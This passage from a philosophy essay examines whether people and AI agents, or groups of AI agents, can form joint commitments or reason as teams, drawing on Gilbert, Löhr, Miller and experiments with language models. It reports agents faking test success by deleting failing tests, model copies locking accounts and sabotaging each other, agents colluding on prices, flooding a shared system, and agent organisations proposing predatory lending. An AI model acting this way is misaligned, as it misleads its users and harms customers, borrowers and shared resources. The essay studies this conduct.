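A defender of team reasoning might use Karpus and Gold's point about levels of explanation to answer that a part could reason as a member of a team without representing any premises. But we would still need to distinguish that part from one that makes the same choices for other reasons. We can do this if the parts' interests conflict. In the first section's Prisoner's Dilemma, a first mover defects because she expects the other player to defect whatever she does, while a team reasoner who trusts her partner cooperates. But if the parts have exactly the same goal and one combination of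 choices is best, first movers and team reasoners choose alike, so only evidence about how the parts reach their choices could distinguish them.

The actor and the critic don't meet Tuomela's collectivity condition either. If all the available actions rarely bring a reward, the critic can predict this perfectly and so achieve its aim, while the system as a whole does badly. The designer included the critic to serve a purpose within the system, but the critic doesn't act for that reason.

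Gilbert's theory is the hardest for a part to satisfy. Parts would have to express their readiness to each other and have the standing to rebuke one another. Someone who feels guilty about watching a film instead of working usually blames herself, not one of her parts, even if it may seem as though the part that wanted to work is rebuking the part that didn't. If the first part had a claim on the second, it could also waive that claim. A waiver could explain why people feel less guilty when they have decided in advance to take the evening off, but a decision by one person, like Sophia's about lunch, explains it just as well.

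Ngo's sub-agents would come closer to meeting these demands, since they understand their situation and make agreements. He finds them plausible only at a high level, such as when one corresponds to a broad worldview, and less plausible the smaller they are. But if a part can make decisions, keep promises and hold other parts to theirs, it is unclear why we should call it part of one mind rather than one of several minds sharing a body.

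## Can people and AI systems form a "we"?

Suppose Ruth is building a theatre's booking website with an AI agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs as well as write replies. She types, "Let's finish the payment page today. I'll do the form if you do the tests." The agent replies, "Sounds good, I'll start on the tests." At four o'clock Ruth loses interest and closes her laptop without telling the agent.

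If the agent were a human colleague, Gilbert would say that Ruth and her colleague had made a joint commitment. Each would owe it to the other to do their part and could rebuke the other for not doing it. Ruth would also have needed her colleague's agreement to stop early. It is much less clear that any of this holds between Ruth and the agent.

Salice and Michael (2017), in *Joint commitments and group identification in human-robot interaction*, discuss five problems that engineers could face in building robots that take part in commitments, and propose solutions. They also think that a joint commitment involves a group, so the human has to identify with the robot. An agent might do everything that a party to a commitment must do while Ruth still regards it as a tool, or Ruth might feel that they are a team when the agent can't commit itself to anything.

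### Is "I'll start on the tests" a commitment?

Gilbert requires each party to express genuine readiness, and the agent's words alone are weak evidence of that. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that language models can do what people do to establish that they understand each other, such as settling on the same name for something, without sharing a plan or a goal. If Ruth calls the payment page "the till" and the agent does too, it may only be repeating her word. It gives better evidence if it writes the tests and changes them when Ruth changes the form, because it is then at least following a plan that fits hers.

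Some promises are empty because the agent has no means of keeping them. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies the promises, offers and pledges that AI agents make to their users. An agent works in turns, each lasting from the user's message until the agent hands back control. The paper considers what tools the agent has and whether it can act after its turn ends, schedule later actions, remember earlier sessions and create obligations for third parties. Suppose Ruth's agent tells her, "I'll watch the site overnight and fix anything that breaks." If it can't act after its turn ends, it can't keep that promise. "Once you send me the form, I'll check it" doesn't have this problem, because the agent will run again when Ruth sends the form.

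Engineers can give an agent a scheduler and a memory, but memory also affects who is party to the commitment. If Ruth opens a new session tomorrow, the model may start with no record of what it agreed to today. It could read the agreement in the project's notes and carry on, much as Dora could take over Ben's share of the painting. In Gilbert's theory, though, an agreement doesn't bind a newcomer who hasn't joined it or authorised anyone to commit her. So it matters whether Ruth's agreement is with one session, the model, or the company that runs it.

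### What could engineers build?

*Commitments in Human-Robot Interaction* (Fernandez Castro, Clodic and colleagues, 2019) compares two accounts of what commitments do. On the functional account, they reduce people's uncertainty about whether their partner wants to take part, whether the two of them agree on how to proceed, and whether they both know that they agree. On the normative account, commitments reduce this uncertainty by creating obligations that the other party can insist on. As with Gilbert's walkers, predicting that a partner will slow down is different from being entitled to complain if he doesn't.

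Fernandez Castro and colleagues think that robots should draw on both accounts. Their example is Rackham, a robot that guided visitors round a museum from 2002 to 2005. Rackham kept track of commitments when a visitor chose a destination, but hardly used them on the way there. In the new design, the robot would ask the visitor to follow, check that he was following, and stop and look back if he wasn't. Then it would go over and ask whether everything was all right. If the visitor called "Wait for me!", it would apologise and slow down. They had not yet built this design when they described it.

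Asking the visitor to follow and checking on him would reduce uncertainty, while stopping, looking back and apologising would reflect the normative account. But the engineers would be building the *behaviour* of someone who holds others to their commitments, and a robot can look back reproachfully at a visitor who owes it nothing. Similarly, Ruth's agent could greet her the next morning with "You said you'd do the form," but this would not show that it had the standing to complain.

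### Can a robot be entitled to anything?

Guido Löhr (2022), in *Robot rights in joint action*, argues that even a robot without consciousness could have such standing. He starts from the functions of criticism, praise and apologies. We criticise partners to tell them our conditions for continuing to cooperate, praise them to encourage them, and apologise to signal that we will meet their conditions in future. Löhr assumes that words like "entitled" apply correctly wherever they serve these functions, an assumption he calls only "not implausible".

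Löhr then imagines a hiker, Anita, who behaves like anyone else but has no conscious experience. If her companion Arnold walks off without telling her, it still makes sense for her to criticise him. Löhr thinks her criticism would make just as much sense if she were a robot that behaved the same way.

This doesn't apply to every robot. If Arnold walks away from a simple robot borrowed from a company, he owes an explanation to the company at most. Löhr has in mind future robots he calls "cooperobs", which can tell justified from unjustified criticism, respond to it, and refuse to cooperate. In one example, a household robot remembers that John pushed it and won't make him a sandwich until he apologises.

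Löhr also argues that a cooperob's duties would be its own, not its maker's. If it put too much salt in the soup, it could explain that it had measured wrongly or promise to do better. Its maker could only have an engineer explain the algorithm, as a neuroscientist might explain why a child spilled his milk.

Ruth's agent may already meet some of Löhr's conditions. It can dispute her claim that it broke the login page, and it can decline a request. But if it apologises whenever she complains, even when she is wrong, it isn't assessing her criticism. The household robot has its own conditions for working with John, but Ruth's agent may have none for working with her.

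Löhr's argument is weakest where it moves from what is useful to what is true. Ruth may find that typing "You were wrong to delete that test" makes the agent more careful. This gives her a reason to type it, but the agent may still have owed her nothing. Löhr could reply that owing is just a matter of how people use such words, but that is close to the assumption he doesn't argue for.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) puts even more weight on social practice. It draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who explained meaning through how people track each other's commitments and entitlements. On this view, having a commitment is a standing that people give a system, so an agent would not become a party just by becoming more capable. People would have to start counting it as one, and Ruth could hardly do that on her own.

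Even if Löhr is right, the agent gets weaker rights than Gilbert's theory gives José or Marta. Anita is entitled to hear that Arnold is leaving, but Löhr doesn't claim that Arnold needs her permission. She can refuse to hike with him again, but that differs from refusing to release him now. Löhr also accepts that a robot's owner keeps the right to turn it off.

Ruth's agent might reply "No problem, see you tomorrow!" whenever she wants to stop. If it could never reply anything else, its reply is not really consent. Developers could train it to object, but few users would want to need an agent's permission to stop working, and it is hard to see why its refusal would bind them.

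### Joint actions and "joint doings"

In *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, Seumas Miller (2025) argues that existing robots cannot, strictly speaking, perform joint actions. Two men who lift a piano onto a truck have the interdependent goals that his theory requires. Two robots could lift the piano and adjust to each other's movements, but Miller calls this a "joint doing" because the robots are carrying out a function that people gave them. When a person and a robot lift the piano, the same result achieves the person's goal and fulfils the robot's function. Ruth and the agent could finish the payment page in this way too.

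Miller argues that robots don't have beliefs or intentions that they could be conscious of, can't choose their ultimate ends, and care about nothing, so they can't recognise a moral duty or act for the sake of one. A robot might therefore fill a simple role such as storing furniture in a warehouse, but not a police officer's role, which involves moral rights and duties. In Miller's view, only a robot's designers, operators and owners can answer for what it does. This may leave some actions for which no one is responsible. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that chatbots are a more convincing example of this problem than autonomous weapons. For example, if Ruth's agent assures her that the payment page is secure, its designers never gave her that assurance.

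Miller's reasons don't all count equally against a joint commitment. Gilbert denies that the obligations in joint action are moral ones, so an agent that can't recognise a moral duty might still owe Ruth the tests. Marta and José also don't have to choose their ultimate ends to walk to the bank. The lack of intentions is a more serious problem, because a joint commitment is a commitment of the will, and something without a will can't help to make one. But Miller mostly asserts that robots lack intentions, with little argument. He also describes robots as limited to specialised tasks with precise rules, which fits a furniture-moving robot better than a language model that can suggest what "finished" should mean for a payment page.

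*Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) argues that an AI system can be accountable if it has strong enough commitments to the relevant norms, and that researchers can test whether it does. But an agent can be committed to a norm without being committed to a person. It might be firmly committed to writing correct tests without owing them to Ruth.

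### Expert in means, silent on ends

In *The AI-Stance*, Strasser and Wilby look for something between using a tool and acting together in the full sense. They reject Donald Davidson's view that only a creature with language and a large, coherent set of beliefs can act intentionally, since young children seem to cooperate without such a set of beliefs. They also reject Searle's view that only living things can have intentions, because there may be more than one way to be an agent.

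They propose a "minimal" kind of joint action, with different conditions for the human and the machine. The human treats the machine as fully rational in choosing means but unable to evaluate or reconsider ends. Ruth might let the agent decide how to store the bookings, for example, but she wouldn't ask it whether the theatre should sell tickets online.

This describes much of their work well, but means and ends are hard to separate. The agent might point out that storing customers' card details would save time but put the customers at risk. Here it is comparing two aims, even if it got both from its training or from Ruth. People also get many of their aims from parents and employers, so the origin of an aim doesn't determine whether an agent can reconsider it. In any case, minimal joint action doesn't require the agent to owe Ruth anything, so the two could act together in this sense without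 a joint commitment.

*Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on legal liability, warns that users may assume they share more with an agent than they do. It uses Bratman's conditions to show what is missing, and concludes that AI agents create a "functional illusion" of shared activity. For example, Ruth may think that she and the agent are both trying to make the page work, while the agent makes the tests pass by deleting the ones that fail. The paper also claims that current AI systems can't form we-intentions or have common knowledge, but it cites a 2004 article for this, which is little evidence about today's language models. Even if that claim is false, Ruth could still be wrong about what the agent is doing.

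### Do people treat an AI partner as one of "us"?

For *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Karpus, Krüger and colleagues ran nine online experiments with almost 2,000 participants. They told each participant whether their partner was a person or an AI agent, and paid them for the points they won. The AI cooperated as often as people had in the same position.

In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player choose either 70 points each or 100 for themselves and nothing for the first player. When the first player was a person, 75% of the second players who got to choose shared the points. When the first player was an AI, only 34% did, although participants had expected the AI to be as cooperative as a person.

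Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated the Trust game and a Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with 604 participants from the American study. The table also includes two games played only in the American study, Stag Hunt and Chicken, which is similar to Hawk-Dove:

| | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
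|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player, US | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Trust, second player, Japan | 66% | 56% | 82% | 70% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, US | 49% | 36% | 59% | 51% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% | 48% | 45% |
| Chicken, US | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt, US | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

The Stag Hunt tested whether people simply wanted to beat the machine. A player who did not cooperate with a cooperative partner would get 50 points instead of 100 but still finish ahead, because the partner would get nothing. Cooperation with the AI was not significantly lower in this game, so the Americans seem to have wanted the points rather than a win over the machine.

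In the last American experiment, the second player could take a risk that benefited only the first player, who then chose whether to split four stars equally or keep them all. Among first players whose partner took the risk, 43% shared when the partner was a person and 22% when it was an AI. Those who kept everything felt less guilty if their partner was an AI. This differs from how people usually treat members of another group, with whom they cooperate less because they expect less cooperation in return.

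In the Trust game, people's treatment of humans and AI differed significantly less in Japan than in the United States. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the difference between the countries was not statistically clear. Japanese participants who had exploited an AI reported an average guilt of 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans.

The 2025 paper describes this kind of exploitation as absent in Japan, but its results are better evidence for a lower level of exploitation there than for none. When the researchers combined the two games, including Prisoner's Dilemma players only if they expected cooperation, 69% of the Japanese participants cooperated with people and 61% with AI. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

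The American results suggest that many people don't identify with an AI partner. Participants cooperated less with the AI even though they expected about as much cooperation from it as from a person, so a lack of assurance, in Sugden's sense, doesn't explain the difference. Those who cooperated with the AI were more likely to give selfish reasons, while those who cooperated with people were more likely to mention mutual interests.

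But someone who *did* identify with the AI might still have kept the 100 points. In the main experiments, the AI's points benefited nobody, so the best outcome for a team of a person and a program might be the one that earned the person the most money. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, such a team does best if the AI cooperates and the person defects. Some participants in a repeat of the American Trust game learned that the AI was earning money for an institution and still exploited it, but they may have cared little about the institution. A better test would give the AI's winnings to a particular person. Cooperation in Japan also doesn't prove that participants identified with the AI, since they may have cared about their reputation or imagined that somebody would benefit.

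The 2025 study is also limited to AI agents that serve someone else, such as another person's self-driving car. Ruth has little to gain by exploiting an agent that is writing her tests. The results are more relevant to how she might treat an agent negotiating with her on behalf of a supplier.

The experiments also don't show whether an AI can be a party to a commitment. The AI in these games chose at random whether to cooperate, at the same rate as people had cooperated. It did not reason about what was best for the pair or commit itself to anything.

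### Playing a part and being a party

An agent can be a good partner without being party to a commitment. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops questionnaires for rating how cooperative a human or artificial partner seems. It builds on a theory that successful teams have common ground and that their members can predict and redirect each other. Ruth's agent could do well by these standards if it knew the project, did what she expected and changed course when she asked.

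The difference between a reliable partner and a party to a joint commitment shows when one side stops. Suppose the agent gives up halfway through the tests. If it is only a reliable partner, Ruth may be surprised, restart it, and perhaps complain to the company. If it is a party to a joint commitment, it has failed to give her something it owed her, and she can rebuke the agent itself. Now suppose Ruth stops. If the agent is only a reliable partner, she has at most wasted some computing time, but if it is a party, she has failed to give it something she owed it. A joint commitment requires obligations in both directions, and many people who could accept that the agent owes Ruth the tests would find it harder to believe that she owes the agent the form.

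Ruth may still owe the form to somebody else. If her colleague Sam is waiting for the payment page, she has let him down by closing her laptop, and he can complain. In that case, the commitment is between Ruth and Sam, and the agent was helping her keep it.

Team reasoning would require less of the agent, which would only have to find the best plan for the project and do its own part. If the agent only carries out Ruth's instructions, it is more like a member of the team Bacharach describes, in which a director works out the plan. In either case, Ruth doesn't need the agent's permission to leave at four o'clock.

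## Do groups of AI agents reason as teams?

Ruth's agent had a human partner, but AI agents also work with each other. In older systems, programmers wrote the team's standpoint into every agent. Language models learn their behavior in training, so researchers have to test whether groups of them reason as teams.

### Agents built to work together

In the mid-1990s, Milind Tambe was building simulated attack helicopters for military training. Each pilot was a separate program, and the pilots coordinated by following plans written for particular situations. The plans failed when something unforeseen happened. In one exercise, a commander broke off a fight and flew home without telling its company, which stayed at the battle position. In another, a scout crashed into a hillside and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report.

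Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997) replaced these plans with a general model of teamwork called STEAM, which builds on Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's theory of joint intentions. In that theory, if a member privately discovers that the team has achieved its goal, can't achieve it or no longer needs to, the member must make this mutually known, usually by telling the others. So when the commander sees that the fight is over, it can stop fighting but must tell its company before flying home.

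STEAM is close to Gilbert's theory in how a team forms. One member makes a request, and there is no joint commitment until all the others confirm. It differs in how a commitment ends, because the commander has to notify the others but doesn't need their permission. Participants in Gomez-Lavin and Rachar's follow-up study seemed to take a similar view of people who leave a joint action. However, a STEAM agent can't leave just because it has lost interest. The model's rules, about 300 in total, don't mention helicopters, and Tambe reused the model for a simulated football team.

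The "imagined We" is closer to team reasoning. In *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation*, Stacy, Li and colleagues (2021) start with an ideal in which one mind directs all the agents as if they were its limbs. No such mind exists, so each agent imagines one, using only information that is public among them, and works out what that mind would want and do.

In one simulated game, a signaller knows which item on a grid is the target, and a receiver doesn't. If either reaches it, both gain 8, but both lose 1 for each step either takes. The signaller can fetch the target or name its colour or shape. Suppose it says "red" when there are two red items, a circle 2 steps from the signaller and 6 from the receiver, and a square 7 steps from the signaller and 3 from the receiver. A joint mind would send the signaller if the target were the circle, for a gain of 6 instead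 of 2, and the receiver if it were the square, for 5 instead of 1. Because the signaller spoke instead of fetching the item, the receiver infers that the target is the square and goes there.

With nine items on the grid, pairs of these agents earned 71.5% of what a central controller with full information would have earned. Pairs whose receiver interpreted the word without considering who should walk earned 3.7%. Pairs that considered only who should walk, and chose among truthful words at random, earned 19.4%. The joint standpoint clearly helps here, but the programmers built it into both agents.

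### Matching without talking

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 language models the questions that Bardsley and colleagues had asked people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. One question offers Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening, each worth 10 points. As in the original experiments, the models had to pick, guess or coordinate, but their partner was another language model.

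The researchers ran each question 90 times and measured how often two randomly chosen answers matched. A score of 1 is what random choice would give, and with five options the highest possible score is 5. When they pooled models from different families, the models beat people at picking. They also kept up with people on the other two tasks in Amsterdam, but did clearly worse in Nottingham. Groups from a single family matched more often:

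| | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

Aharon and colleagues write that people still did better than single model families at guessing and coordinating in Nottingham. In these averages, however, people did better only than Qwen, and only at coordinating.

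The difference in scores between picking and coordinating is better evidence about team reasoning than the scores themselves, because nobody gains by matching when they pick. People's scores rose by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham when they tried to coordinate, while the two model families' scores rose by only 0.15 to 0.29. Most of the models' agreement was therefore present even when they had no reason to agree, which suggests that it comes from similar training.

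One Nottingham question offers a choice between winning champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy. People's score rose from 1.46 when they simply picked an option to 4.33 when they tried to coordinate, mostly by choosing money. The models' score fell slightly, from 2.8 to 2.71, and they most often chose chocolate when trying to coordinate.

Raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B didn't help. The model often wrote a longer argument and then chose the first option on the list, although the list was in random order. Telling the models that they and their partner were from Nottingham helped more. On the question about times of the week, nearly all of them then chose Saturday night. This instruction gave them a better idea of what stands out to people, which a team needs when its best options are tied, but it didn't change their objective.

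Agreement among models may not help a person coordinate with one. When Aharon and colleagues mixed people's answers with GPT-oss-120B's, the coordination score in Nottingham was 0.87 lower than for people alone.

Similarity can also hurt models that work only with each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents, all running on the same model, that had to build a game together. Eighteen of them each created a separate branch of the code and named it "mvp-game-loop", though the branches needed different names. As in Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma, the best plan required the members to do different things, and their similarity made it harder to settle who would do what. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents could talk to each other but still settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time.

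### Paying into a common pool

In Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues' *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), seven agents play 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each gets 20 tokens a round and decides how many to put into a pool, which the experimenters multiply by 1.6 and share equally. If all seven use the same pool, an agent gets back only about 0.23 tokens for each one it contributes, so each agent does best by contributing nothing, but the group does best if everyone contributes everything. Agents can also join an institution whose members may pay to reward or punish each other. The prompts give the rules but no goal.

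Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in an earlier experiment. OpenAI's reasoning models contributed less, averaging 5.4 for o1-mini and 9.2 for o1-preview. More than half the agents running on each of these two models were free riders, who contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

The paper concludes that reasoning makes models less cooperative, but the results for a third reasoning model, o3-mini, are less clear. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 as the experimenters raised its reasoning effort, while its share of free riders went from 7% to 0% to 30%. At the highest setting it earned about 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025.

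An agent that free-rides in this game may be reasoning well about its own tokens, since nobody told it to care about the group's. An agent that contributes may be reasoning as a team member, but it may also be generous or contribute out of habit.

A game in which the team's best plan changes can help to separate habit from reasoning. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) report 3,950 such games with five current models in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*. Six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, there is a probability *p* that a catastrophe destroys everything they have left. Each player keeps 40(1 − *p*) units on average if nobody contributes, and 20 for certain if everyone contributes 20. A team that wants the highest average payoff should therefore contribute nothing when *p* is below 1/2, and 120 in total when it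 is above.

When six copies of the same model played together, four of the five models contributed about 20 each at every positive level of risk. At *p* = 0.1, they gave up an expected 36 each to be sure of 20. A very cautious team might do this, but four of the five models also contributed when there was no risk, where contributing helps nobody.

The original prompt said that the group "must" reach the target. Huynh and colleagues tried neutral wording, and then added that only the player's own payoff mattered. The table shows the average contribution per player:

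| | Neutral, *p* = 0 | Own payoff, *p* = 0 | Own payoff, *p* = 0.1 | Own payoff, *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best equal plan for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Instructions to cooperate don't explain why models contributed at zero risk, since most still did so when the wording was neutral. Only GPT-5.6 Luna came close to the group's best plan at both low and high risk, and it did so when told to care only about itself. A self-interested player can follow the group's best plan at high risk because everyone contributing 20 is also a Nash equilibrium there.

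Ignorance of the payoffs doesn't fully explain the habit either. In separate questions, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified the strategy with the higher payoff at each level of risk, but they played the same way regardless.

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite looks like an ideal team member only when it plays with copies of itself. Those groups reached the target every time, but when Qwen3-235B took one of the six places, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 in every round except the last, when it contributed nothing, and the other players had not contributed extra to cover the shortfall. Six copies of Qwen3-235B reached the target in only 2% of games, because nearly all of them stopped contributing at the same time.

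### Copies with different instructions

Agents that run on the same model don't automatically treat each other as "us". Anthropic told three instances of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began locking each other's accounts and writing scripts to shut down each other's work.

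The outcome depended on the model. A truce ended 98% of the runs with Claude Mythos 5, while most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which version of the program ran best, and the losers gave up their own instructions and accepted the result. This looks like a joint commitment, but it is also a bargain, since the agent using the language Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral to the others and would probably favour Rust.

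Talk of "us" isn't reliable evidence of team reasoning either. In another Anthropic experiment, three to eight competing agents sold goods, each aiming to maximise its own profit. Given a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One had warned in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". But a seller who cares only about its own profit also has a reason to avoid a price war if the others can retaliate. The agents kept matching each other's prices even after the experimenters removed the channel, because they could still see each other's public listings.

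### Effective organisations with narrow members

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with groups of agents that have different roles, such as research director or cost analyst. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their main results are for its 2025 model Claude Opus 4.1. They used ten consulting tasks, based on conduct that US federal agencies had punished, and two software tasks. In every task, the most profitable or efficient solution conflicted with ethical behaviour.

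In one task, a bank wants to earn more from consumer loans. Shen and colleagues report that a single agent refused to target the most profitable customers, because this would be predatory lending, and proposed a financial health programme instead. An organisation of agents proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing. Both were scored from 0 to 1 on business value and on ethics, which here means keeping to the published principles that Anthropic uses to train its models. The organisation scored 0.8 for business value and 0.35 for ethics, while the single agent scored 0.1 and 1.0.

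Across the consulting tasks, organisations scored 0.55 higher than single agents on business and 0.48 lower on ethics. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal got a perfect ethics score, but this explained only about 22% of the ethics gap. Human raters, who didn't know which system had written each proposal, also judged the organisations' proposals less ethical, giving them an average of 0.38, against 0.72 for single agents' proposals.

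The organisations served their clients well, but most of their members weren't thinking about the best plan for the whole. Managers divided up the work, and agents with narrow tasks, such as searching the web or projecting revenue, tended to ignore ethical considerations. Some agents raised concerns, but others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In a software task, one agent wrote a fairly balanced program for recommending news, yet it approved a colleague's script that favoured misinformation. These organisations were more like Bacharach's team with a director than a team whose members all compare the possible combinations of actions.

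Team reasoning might not have led to better proposals. If the team's only objective had been the bank's profit, members who thought carefully about the whole plan might have chosen the same loans. The single agent did better partly because it considered the whole problem and partly because it aimed at more than profit.

The gap doesn't appear in all groups of agents. With Claude Opus 4.5, it nearly disappeared in the consulting tasks and in a software task about treating sepsis, but didn't shrink in the news task. GPT models showed little or no gap. Varying the size and structure of the consultancy across 90 organisations made much less difference than the choice of model.

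### A test that could separate the explanations

A version of the pie game described earlier could distinguish team reasoning from shared habits. Suppose two slices pay each player 10, and an odd slice pays each player *x*. Each player sees the slices in a different random order with different labels, so two copies can't match just because both prefer the first one. As before, trying for 10 is worth 5 on average, so a team that wants the highest average payoff should choose the odd slice if *x* is above 5 and try for 10 if *x* is below 5.

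An agent that makes its best reply to a random partner would never choose the odd slice while *x* is below 10, and an agent that simply prefers whatever stands out would choose it regardless of *x*. An individual reasoner who expects exactly half the other players to choose the odd slice would also switch at 5. To rule this out, the experimenter should ask the agents what they expect the others to choose.

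The experimenter could then change the partner. If agents succeed only because they were trained similarly, they should do worse with a model from another family. Agents that use team reasoning should do just as well with any partner, including a person, as long as they have grounds to believe that the partner uses it too.

An experimenter could test the effect of instructions by running the collective-risk game with a prompt that states the goal is the group's total payoff, which Huynh and colleagues did not try. A team reasoner should then contribute nothing at a risk of 0.1 and 20 at a risk of 0.9. An agent that does this only when the prompt states the group's goal may be able to reason as part of a team, but it needs to be told which team it is on. The pie game would still be necessary, because this version wouldn't distinguish a team reasoner from an agent that wants the best for the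 group and expects everyone else to contribute 20 at high risk.

### Which "we"?

If an AI system can reason as a member of a team, its choice will depend on who it counts as the team. It might count only the earlier and later steps of its own work in a single conversation, which are like Jo's successive selves. This suits a task that one agent can finish alone, but it can go badly when many agents share a resource. Anthropic had agents manage jobs for a system with limited capacity, and they flooded it with automated requests, as often as 30 times a second. One run had 2.4 million requests and only 117 accepted jobs. Asking more often may have been sensible for an agent trying to get its own job through, but it worked very badly for the group.

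Agents that asked what all the running copies should do might have taken turns. But agents reasoning this way could also see price-fixing as good teamwork, since the customers who pay the higher prices aren't copies. Copies also work for different people, so an agent that considers only what is best for copies in general may give up its own user's goal, as the losing agents did in the programming contest. It may also not know which copies count as "we", because a developer can create or stop copies while it is deciding.

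The team could instead be the organisation that the agent serves. If the three programming agents all worked for one company, they could consider which language the company wanted, and ask a person if they couldn't tell. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents asked for a human to intervene. But an agent that identifies only with a bank may overlook the bank's borrowers, so it would need an objective that gives some weight to people outside the team.

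An AI system, like a person, can't use instrumental reasoning to choose between these teams. Its training and instructions may determine the choice, perhaps unintentionally. To find out which team an agent chooses, an experimenter could offer it three plans, one best for its user, one best for all its copies and one best for the company that runs it, without saying whose interests matter. The experimenter could then tell the agent that it is "one of three agents working for the same company" and see whether its choice changes while the payoffs stay the same.
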